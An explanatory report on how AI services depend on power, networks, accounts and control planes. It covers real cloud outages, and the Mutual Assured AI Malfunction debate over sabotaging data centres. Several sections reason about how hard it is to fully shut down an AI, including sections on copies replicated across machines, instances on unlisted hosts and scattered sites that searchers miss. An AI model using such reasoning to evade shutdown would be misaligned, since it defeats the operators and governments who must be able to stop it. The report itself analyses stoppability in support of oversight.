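# How dependence on human-run infrastructure makes AI systems vulnerable, and what spreading them over many machines changes

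## What a networked AI runs on, and what it takes to stop one

Most people who use an AI system use it over a network. The computing happens in a data centre, often in another country, on machines that a company owns or rents. The service depends on electricity, network links, replacement parts, money and staff, and losing any of them can interrupt it. This dependence is a problem for businesses and individuals who rely on the service, but it reassures people who worry about a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users, because it gives somebody a way to stop the system. Engineers keep services running by spreading them over many machines. Whether that also makes a service harder to stop depends on how they divide the work.

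### From a question to an answer

A trained large language model, the kind of AI that writes text, consists of a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance, and a popular service runs many instances of the same model at once.

The question travels over the internet to the operator, the organisation that runs the machines. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, describe the stages that follow at Microsoft, where they work. A gateway receives the request. A load balancer, which keeps testing the machines behind it, sends the request to a healthy one with spare capacity. An inference engine on that machine, the program that has loaded the weights, computes the answer. The control plane, the software that controls what a service's machines run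 and where they send traffic, operates alongside these stages.

An instance works in two phases (*Simulate Before You Scale*, 2026). It processes the whole question in parallel, then produces the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It keeps intermediate results for every token in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic. If a chip fails halfway through a reply, those results are lost. In most current systems, another instance then has to process the conversation again from the beginning (Cao, Han and colleagues, *LUMEN*, 2026).

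All these machines need power and cooling. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a study by the Uptime Institute, which researches data centres, reports that power problems caused 45% of operators' most recent significant outages in a 2025 survey. Only 96 operators answered that question, and the institute does not yet cover large AI data centres separately, so the figure describes data centres in general. Even a brief interruption to cooling can force GPU systems to slow down or shut off, according to *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026). Failures outside the building also cause outages, and breaks in fibre and cables were the most common cause of those that became public in 2025.

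A worldwide shortage of generators, transformers and switchgear has pushed some data-centre owners towards second-hand equipment or suppliers with no track record in the field, and Donnellan and colleagues believe this contributed to several failures. Of the operators and vendors who answered their question on human error, 92% said it had played at least a minor part in an outage.

The Microsoft figures show how much work staff still do on an AI service. Ranganathan and colleagues reviewed 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. Automatic monitoring caught 115 of them before customers complained. In 44 cases engineers had to change code or settings by hand, and in 75 they only watched until the trouble passed, though someone still had to decide that watching was enough. A quarter of the incidents in May took about 49 hours or more to bring under control. These figures come from a single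 company, which released only aggregated data.

Payment for a networked AI goes through accounts. The user needs one with the AI company, and an AI company that rents its machines needs one with a cloud provider. Either account can lapse, or someone can close it.

Any item on this list can be a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops the whole system. A spare generator or a second network line each removes one such point. Engineers have added spares for decades, and Donnellan and colleagues find that outages now come less often from one broken part and more often from interactions among software, networks and outside suppliers.

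### Four meanings of switching off

People who say someone could "just switch off" a networked AI may mean any of four things, some much harder to do than others.

The smallest way to stop a networked AI is to end one instance. For a service with many instances, the loss is barely an outage. Cao and colleagues simulated a cluster of four instances of Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, and made one fail. The average wait for the first token rose from 1.16 to 4.69 seconds, mostly because the three remaining instances had to take on the extra traffic. Only 2.7% of the requests in the affected period had been running on the instance that failed. The failed instance reloaded its weights and rejoined the cluster, and waits returned to normal. Software built to keep the service up will tend to undo the stop unless the operator also tells the control plane to leave an instance off.

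When a service closes, customers can no longer reach the model. This happened in June 2026 to Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's statement that its other models would stay available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Anthropic could restore access quickly because the weights had stayed in storage throughout.

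Stopping every instance is a stricter condition, because no copy can be left running anywhere, whether for customers, the company's own staff or anyone else who holds the weights. Retiring a model does not guarantee this. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use it and developers can apply for access.

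A full shutdown means that no instance runs and nobody can restart a stored copy without permission. This is hard to achieve because stored files survive power cuts. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, expressly so that it can bring them back. Such an archive is compatible with a full shutdown if the company guards it well and holds the only copies. If anyone else has the weights, the company cannot complete the shutdown on its own. It also matters whose permission is required, since a government that orders a shutdown may not accept that the company can reverse it at will.

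### Whole copies and pieces

There are two basic ways to spread a model over several machines. Replication means making several complete copies, any of which can keep running if the others stop. Sharding means dividing one model into pieces on different machines, and the model needs all of them to run.

The biggest models do not fit into the memory of one GPU, so operators of large services split each copy over a group of GPUs and run many such groups. According to Cao and colleagues, the failure of any one GPU disables its group's whole copy, while the other groups keep running. The GPUs in a group often sit in a single machine for speed. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) points out that the machine is then a single point of failure for that copy, since losing one power supply or network link makes every piece of it unavailable. *Simple is Better*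 (2026) mentions that providers may run several whole clusters of the same model, partly for reliability.

The difference between copies and pieces shows up in two short formulas, both of which AWS's *Availability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, gives to its customers. Availability is the share of time in which something works. Where a system needs every part, its availability is the product of the parts' availabilities:

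A(system) = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

Take five parts that each work 99% of the time. Together they work 0.99⁵ = 95.1% of the time, which leaves about 18 days of downtime a year. Where any one of N equal parts suffices, the system fails only when all of them fail at once:

A(system) = 1 − (1 − A)ᴺ

With the same five parts, the chance of total failure at a given moment is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. That comes to about three milliseconds of downtime a year.

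*Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) cites a measured average uptime of 99.5% for GPU machines, which is about seven minutes of downtime a day. By the first formula, a model split across ten such machines, with no spares, would work only 95.1% of the time, about the same as the five parts at 99%. The model can also take longer to recover than the broken machine, because in many systems the software shuts down and restarts the entire job when one process fails.

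The second formula holds only if each machine can handle the full load, as Brooker (2023) notes in *Exponential Value at Linear Cost*. Few AI services have that much idle hardware. When Cao and colleagues made a quarter of the instances fail in simulated clusters of 4 to 64 instances, replication kept the service running, but the load on each remaining instance rose by a third. The wait for the first token roughly quadrupled at every cluster size, a delay users would have noticed.

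### The arithmetic for someone who wants to stop it

The two formulas swap for someone trying to stop the system. To stop a replicated system, they must stop every copy, so the chances multiply. Suppose there are 100 independent copies and the searcher has a 0.99 chance of finding and stopping each one. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the chance for each copy is 0.95, the total drops to about 0.006. To stop a system sharded without spares, the searcher needs to stop only one piece, so even a poor searcher will probably succeed.

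| Chance of stopping any given machine | Chance of stopping all 100 complete copies | Chance of halting one model in 100 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | practically 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | practically 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | practically 1 |
| 0.05 | practically 0 | 0.994 |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.63 |

The last column is about halting the model, which is less than a full shutdown. The remaining pieces survive, and an operator who kept the complete file can load the missing piece onto another machine.

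The chances in the middle column are low, but they improve greatly if the searcher can try again. A second sweep with the same 0.99 chance of stopping each surviving copy leaves an average of one copy in 10,000 running, and raises the chance of having stopped all 100 from 0.37 to 0.99. This assumes that the survivors don't multiply between sweeps and that the first sweep missed them by chance. If the searcher missed a copy because it runs on an unlisted machine, searching the same list again will miss it too.

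### What the copies have in common

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that the parts fail, or a searcher stops them, independently of one another. This is rarely true, because copies of a model often run the same software, on chips from the same supplier, under the same company's accounts and over the same networks. AWS warns in *Availability with dependencies* that such calculations give only a rough order of magnitude.

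This result depends heavily on the assumption. If the five copies, each working 99% of the time, all depend on a single control plane that works 99.9% of the time, the service can't be up more often than the control plane, however many copies it has. Its downtime rises from three milliseconds a year to almost nine hours.

An outage at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how such a dependence can disable a system spread over many machines. OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters of machines around the world. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, on 11 December 2024 its engineers installed a new monitoring service on all of them within about half an hour. The service had shown no fault in a test on a smaller cluster, but on large clusters it flooded the control plane with requests and brought it down. The instances could have kept working, but programs on the machines used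 the control plane to look up one another's network addresses. Stored addresses hid the damage for about 20 minutes while the installation continued, and then services failed everywhere. The engineers found the cause within minutes but could not remove the new service, because the command had to pass through the failed control plane. Full recovery took more than four hours.

Shared dependence makes a service less reliable than its number of copies suggests, but it mostly helps someone who wants to stop the service. If all 100 copies run under one account, a 0.99 chance of closing that account and ending everything under it gives a 0.99 chance of stopping them all, compared with 0.37 for separate searches. The export-control order of June 2026 worked this way. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reported that access through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft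 would return some time after Anthropic's own, so the suspension had reached those clouds as well. One order to one company was enough only because the company complied and controlled access to the copies, and it would not have stopped a stranger from running their own copy of the weights.

The control plane is also what operators normally use to stop instances. If they are locked out of it, as OpenAI was, instances that are already running do not stop immediately, and the operators would have to cut the power or the network instead.

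Ending one instance may also not stop the activity it was part of. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis of how AI systems might cause a catastrophe. Where several instances work together, or pass their output to other automated systems, stopping one ends the wider activity only if the rest depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that monitoring, clear boundaries between systems and a rehearsed shutdown procedure can still keep such systems stoppable, provided that the people in charge plan for the whole process and can tell in time that something is wrong. They add that an independent backup makes it easier to switch off a dangerous system that people rely on, but more instances of the dangerous system make it harder. Stopping a system late also does not undo what other people and programs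 have already done with its output.

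## Software faults that stopped cloud services: the outages of October and November 2025

Two outages in October and November 2025 show how far one fault in shared software can spread, even when the hardware is working. The October outage began in a program that maintains a list of addresses at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and it disrupted services for more than 14 hours. The November outage began in a file that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for other firms' websites, sends to every machine in its network.

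### How an address disappeared

Programs on a network find one another by name, using the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that translates each name into a machine's numerical address. A program keeps each address for a while and then looks it up again. If the directory has no address for a name, the program can't open a new connection, even if the machine at the other end is working normally.

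On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS lost the addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, sites that are meant to fail independently. The fault hit Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls the company's most popular region.

DynamoDB uses so many load balancers there that AWS leaves the upkeep of its DNS records to software. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. A Planner checks the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the ones each name should lead to. An Enactor then copies the latest plan into DNS. Three Enactors work independently in three availability zones, so that the loss of one does no harm. That night two of them collided:

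1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of those.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's regional address with its old one.
4. The fast Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans, and deleted the one that the slow Enactor had just put in force.

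This was a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. At 11:48 pm Pacific time, every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand. The spare Enactors protected the service against losing one, but they all had the same flaw, and this collision could happen only because more than one was running.

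### From one database to a day of failures

Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored all the records by 2:25 am. By 2:40 am customers could connect to DynamoDB again. Most of the outage came after that, because other services had broken while the database was unreachable.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, failed next. Existing machines kept running, but customers could not start new ones. EC2's control software holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that it must keep renewing, and the renewals depend on DynamoDB. Leases expired through the night, and EC2 does not start new virtual machines on a server without one. When DynamoDB came back, the control software tried to renew so many leases at once that its attempts timed out. It queued them again, which added to the load.

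AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several other steps, engineers limited incoming requests at 4:14 am and restarted selected machines of the control system. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 am.

New virtual machines then started without working network connections, because the software that distributes network settings also had a backlog. The load balancers' tests failed on machines that had no settings yet, passed a little later and then failed again. The testing system became overloaded and triggered an automatic failover, which is meant to switch traffic away from parts that seem broken but here took working capacity out of service. Engineers turned the failover off at 9:36 am, and the connection errors stopped.

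Load balancer failures also disrupted Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, and callers heard busy tones or silence. AWS says the main event ended at 2:20 pm on 20 October. Its staff restored the last damaged clusters of Redshift, a data-analysis service, at 4:05 am the next day.

Shutdowns and reboots also go through the lease system, and AWS explains that a server with an expired lease needed a new one before its virtual machines could change state again. The fault would therefore have made it harder for customers to stop machines as well as start them.

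### A file that was too long

Cloudflare's machines stand between websites and their visitors, delivering stored copies of pages and filtering out unwanted traffic. About 20% of the world's websites use them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025).

One of the filters estimates whether a person or an automated program (a bot) sent each request. It relies on a file of traits to look for, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends across its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The filter normally uses about 60 traits and has a fixed limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed. An older version of the software kept running but scored every request as coming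 from a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away real visitors.

Engineers at first suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to go down too. The network fluctuated because only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated. At 14:24 UTC the engineers stopped distributing new files. They then inserted an old one by hand and restarted the routing software. Most traffic recovered by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and the remaining services by 17:06. During much of the outage, customers who were not already logged in could not reach Cloudflare's control panel, because its login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed.

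### Unreachable, but still running

For about three hours on the morning of the Cloudflare outage, some users could not open ChatGPT's website, the site of the video generator Sora or OpenAI's site for developers. OpenAI reports that the iOS and Android apps for ChatGPT and Sora kept working, as did its internal services and its API (the connection through which other companies' programs use its models). It blames a faulty configuration at an unnamed outside network provider, and the times match Cloudflare's outage.

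The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed Claude and Character AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, among the affected websites, using data from Downdetector, which collects users' complaints. Complaints cannot show where a fault lies, but ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors networks from outside, found that services using Cloudflare were still connected to the network and were returning server errors. The models behind Claude and Character AI were probably still running too.

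The evidence from October is less direct. The AI search engine Perplexity went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS in a post quoted in the Oman Observer's *Amazon's cloud unit reports outage, several websites affected* (2025). According to a copy of Perplexity's status log in Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025), the outage began six minutes after DynamoDB's addresses vanished and lasted 3 hours and 2 minutes. A further disruption the same day lasted about five hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in Perplexity* (2025). AWS reports no harm to virtual machines that were already running in Virginia, so any Perplexity models on them should have stayed up.

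None of these failures was a shutdown in any of the stricter senses, and access returned once engineers had repaired an address or a file. Someone who interfered with DNS to stop an AI that had spread would likewise block access only until the addresses were repaired.

### Why so much depends on one part

Thousands of machines need consistent instructions, and the simplest way to provide them is from one source. AWS writes a single DNS plan per region to make it easier to manage capacity that several addresses share. Cloudflare sends its filter file everywhere within minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. A slower rollout, starting with a few machines, would limit the damage from a bad file but leave most of the network without up-to-date protection for longer.

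AWS had faced this problem before, in a December 2021 outage in the same region. AWS (2021) explained that monitoring, internal DNS, authorisation and parts of the EC2 control plane all ran on one internal network.

Both companies responded by adding safeguards around the systems their services shared. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition. Cloudflare began work to check its own files as strictly as files from customers, and to add more switches that turn off a single feature everywhere. Such a switch is also a central control, so it needs to keep working when the rest of the network does not.

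### Outages in 2026

The outage of 23 July 2026 was worse for OpenAI than the one in November 2025. A maintenance change at an infrastructure provider cut traffic within and between regions, so OpenAI's services could not reach systems they depended on. OpenAI moved traffic away from the affected region, but the provider's automatic defences against attack then began dropping traffic in other regions, and engineers had to get those blocks lifted. OpenAI opened the incident at 8:36 am Pacific time, with 12 parts of its API among those affected, according to BTW Media. Everything had recovered by about 2:26 pm.

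Two days later a configuration update broke the login system that ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex share. Engineers removed the update, but a bug disabled the block meant to keep it out, so OpenAI's automatic deployment software reinstalled it and they had to remove it again. This was the company's fourth incident in four days (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together*, 2026).

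On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all failed within about 90 minutes of one another. Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, the most for that service in over a year, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. By that rough measure, the failure affected ChatGPT's users more than the Cloudflare outage did.

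The companies gave different explanations. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company did not disclose what caused the outage, so it may not have been a software fault. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue and OpenAI a routing error, and found no confirmation of a common cause.

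Grok's failure and Claude's are plausibly linked, because Anthropic had agreed in May to run Claude on Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference*, 2026). Anthropic has not said whether the Memphis outage affected it. Some commentators guessed that users of Grok and Claude then overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI's explanation does not support this.

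### What the usual remedies cost, and what they leave shared

A company can protect itself against losing one region by running in several. This requires spare hardware. If N equal regions must carry the full load after any one fails, they need N/(N − 1) times the normal capacity:

| Regions | Hardware needed | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × normal load | 100% |
| 3 | 1.5 × normal load | 50% |
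| 5 | 1.25 × normal load | 25% |

The extra machines should already be running, because customers could not start new ones in Virginia for hours. For an AI service, the extra machines include expensive accelerators.

Customers' accounts and conversations are harder to keep in several regions than model weights, because they change all the time, while weights don't change between releases. During the October outage, customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, but changes took a long time to pass between them and Virginia. A company that switches regions during such a delay may have to work with old data.

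Switching to another region can also depend on the provider. On 26 December 2024, a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre made most requests to ChatGPT and Sora fail. OpenAI kept copies of its databases around the world, but moving a whole region's databases required manual work by the provider, according to OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024). ChatGPT took more than seven hours to recover fully. The same kind of switch would be needed if fire or an attack destroyed a region's buildings.

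Regions of one provider can share software too. For about an hour and a half in October, some Redshift customers in every AWS region could not run queries because Redshift checked their user accounts through the Virginia region. AWS's customer support system switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate users because a separate account system was sending it invalid information. The support system would bypass the account system only if requests to it failed.

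Renting from several cloud providers avoids dependence on any one of them, but the customer must build and test its service on each, keep the data synchronized and pay for spare capacity. InfoQ reports that the October outage led engineers to argue about whether to add regions or leave the public cloud. Even a company with several providers may send all its web traffic through one filter like Cloudflare's, or depend on one login system of its own, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Anthropic uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, but several Claude models still failed together in September.

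Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that customers of AI companies should prepare to switch to a rival's model. They then have to test their software with both models, which may answer the same request differently, and the second provider needs enough capacity to serve them when others are switching too. The coding tool Cursor offers models from several companies, but its maker blamed a disruption in September on simultaneous trouble with Grok and Claude. Rival models can also depend on the same company for computing capacity. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can take the capacity back.

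Running a model on the customer's own hardware is the remedy that removes the most outside dependencies. After the September outage, some commentators suggested keeping a smaller open model, one whose weights anyone can download, as a backup for outages. It can answer without an internet connection or a cloud account. But the customer pays for hardware that may sit idle most of the year, usually gets weaker answers, and still needs electricity and someone to maintain the machine.

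## Physical attacks on data centres, and the proposal to use the threat of them

The software faults at AWS and Cloudflare left the machines intact, and engineers fixed most of the problems within a day. A physical attack can destroy equipment, which the owner then has to replace. AI companies are unusually exposed to this risk because they put so much of their computing into a few very large sites. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. A year earlier, three authors had proposed that governments use the threat of sabotage, including physical attack, to deter rivals from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

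### A few very large sites

Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site is the largest AI data centre now operating, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 comes next at about 946 MW, then OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

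Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 MW at a site in Wisconsin in 2028.

Much computing also happens elsewhere. Epoch AI's list mostly covers sites that will reach at least 100 MW when complete. Smaller sites are harder to find, and together they may use significant power. It would take about 14 sites like Huawei's at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to match the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

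### The strikes in the Gulf

At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March 2026, objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters shut off both the mains power and the backup generators, according to an Amazon notice quoted by the technology news site 404 Media. Amazon then needed permission to turn the power back on. Iran was attacking targets in and around Dubai at the time, in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes.

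Amazon later confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there (The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026)). The damage disrupted services for businesses, banks and government bodies. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage, according to Amazon updates quoted in Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026). Rallies' *Drone Strikes Damage AWS UAE, Bahrain Data Centers Causing Service Outages*, a weaker source, lists virtual machines, file storage and databases among the services with errors.

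Redundancy within the UAE failed. Two of Amazon's three availability zones there were still significantly impaired on 3 March, The Nation Thailand reported. The third was working normally, but some of its services were indirectly affected. Customers commonly plan for the loss of one zone, and those plans failed when two were lost at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. If three equal zones have just enough spare capacity to survive the loss of one, then after two are lost, the remaining zone can carry only half the normal load.

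Separate buildings protect well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit several places at once. Putting more distance between sites gives better protection, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. However, customers are responsible for their own remote backups, and any backups they had placed in nearby Bahrain were exposed to the same war.

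Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). On 24 March, Reuters reported a second disruption in Bahrain that month, amid drone activity. Amazon's public dashboard still listed services as disrupted that day, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), but its last update was on 3 March, so it is poor evidence of how far repairs had progressed.

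### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. Hendrycks defended the idea with a colleague in Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The argument runs as follows:

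1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that overcome even nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never use them.
2. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A small lead could then grow very quickly, or the developers could lose control of what they had built.
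3. Rival states therefore have strong reasons to watch one another's AI projects and to disable any that seems close to such a lead.
4. They can do so, because the most advanced projects depend on large, expensive sites, a fragile supply of chips and companies with weak security.
5. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing, and more reason to accept slower development and mutual inspection.

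The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking for fear of retaliation. Under MAIM, a state would attack pre-emptively, while its rival is still building the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks the options for sabotage, from cyberattacks through covert damage to cables and power connections, assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes to nuclear attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make such a ladder of escalation clear in advance. They also recommend building AI data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Damage to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf strikes also harmed many people with no part in the war, because its customers there included banks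 and governments.

The idea of attacking data centres to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, with members willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, mentions this proposal. Yudkowsky wanted force to back a treaty, whereas the minimal form of MAIM doesn't need one, although its proponents hope it will lead to one.

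Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely this is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how a sequence of events can be unlikely even when each step seems likely.

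### Visible, few and hard to replace

The threat depends on three assumptions about the data centres: an attacker can find them, there are few enough to hit, and the owner would need a long time to replace them. The first is the easiest to justify for today's largest sites. Epoch AI finds them through satellite images, permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible in the images. Intelligence agencies can do at least as well.

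Disabling one training run may require hitting only one site, but stopping a country's AI development requires hitting many more, because a company that loses one data centre can move its training to another. Wildeford and Delaney raise this objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* and add that owners can rebuild.

How quickly they could rebuild depends on whether the supply of new hardware continues. Suppose that a country's total computing capacity doubles every seven months, the pace that Epoch AI found for the record site. If an attack destroys a fraction f of it and construction elsewhere goes on as planned, the country regains its old capacity after

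t = 7 × log₂(1 + f) months

The country would need about 4 months to replace the loss of half its capacity, and about 6.5 months to replace the loss of 90%. Even a total loss would take only seven months to replace, because in that time the country would have added as much capacity as it had before the attack. But seven months after losing 90%, it would have 1.1 times its old capacity instead of the planned 2 times. These estimates are optimistic for the defender because they assume that the attacker strikes only once, that investors keep paying and that chip factories keep producing.

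The supply of chips is as much a weak point as the data centres, because a defender cannot rebuild on schedule without the best AI hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply of that hardware for months or years. But chips already installed keep working, so cutting off the supply does little against a project that has all the computing it needs. To stop such a project, the attacker would still have to disable its data centres.

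### Seeing the building but not the work inside

A satellite image of a data centre shows little about what its chips are doing. The same site can be used to train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and Epoch AI warns against assuming that a whole site is used for one training run. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this could lead a state to sabotage a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or to miss a real breakthrough and act too late.

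Arnold gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Better algorithms can advance AI without a matching increase in chips, and he cites the surprise in Washington when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. Intelligence agencies also have to watch many laboratories working at many sites. Spying can raise tensions, because a state that looks inside a rival's project to judge the danger can also steal the technology. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy, has published similar doubts about whether states would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

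Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want inspections and other checks to supplement spying, and they expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Their critic David Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks. Much of the dispute depends on this difference, which nobody can settle by looking at today's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja show more convincingly that MAIM did not create the visibility problem than that MAIM can work despite it, because an attacker who threatens only one kind of project must be able to recognise that kind.

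MIRI objects that the red lines, meaning the limits that would trigger sabotage if crossed, are unclear and hard to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as one red line and argue that deterrence does not need exact ones. They point out that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tested this by disabling its power grid. The comparison suggests that inexact limits can deter deliberate provocation, but it is less reassuring about a laboratory that automates its research a little more each month.

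### Whether the threat would start a war

Wildeford and Delaney consider escalation the biggest problem. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. If American leaders expected that, they would have no reason to slow down.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even a believable threat would deter a state. A state that continues its AI programme may lose it to sabotage, but stopping would mean losing it for certain. This objection is strongest if the attacker demands an end to all advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to direct the threat at especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so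 that a state could comply and keep the rest of its programme. They add that a state that refuses would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.

Wildeford and Delaney described missile attacks on data centres as far outside accepted behaviour. They wrote before the Gulf strikes, in which drones hit data centres during a war. Those strikes make further attacks easier to imagine, especially in a conflict that has already begun, but they provide little evidence about whether a state would start a conflict with a nuclear power by attacking its AI projects.

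### Buried and scattered sites

A defender can try to put its computers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this impractical for the largest sites because they produce too much heat. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so an underground site as large as New Carlisle would have to get rid of about a gigawatt, and its cooling equipment and power lines would probably reveal it. Construction would also be slow and costly. One reader, defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that a rival could threaten to attack such a site while it was being built. The attack could then come earlier, when there is less evidence that the project is dangerous.

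Scattering computers among ordinary buildings avoids the heat problem. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW could be split among eleven sites of just under 100 MW each, about the size at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes sparse, or among more than a hundred sites of 10 MW. Whether those sites could train one model together is a separate technical question. If they all had to work together and there were no spares, an attacker would need to find and disable only one site to stop the training.

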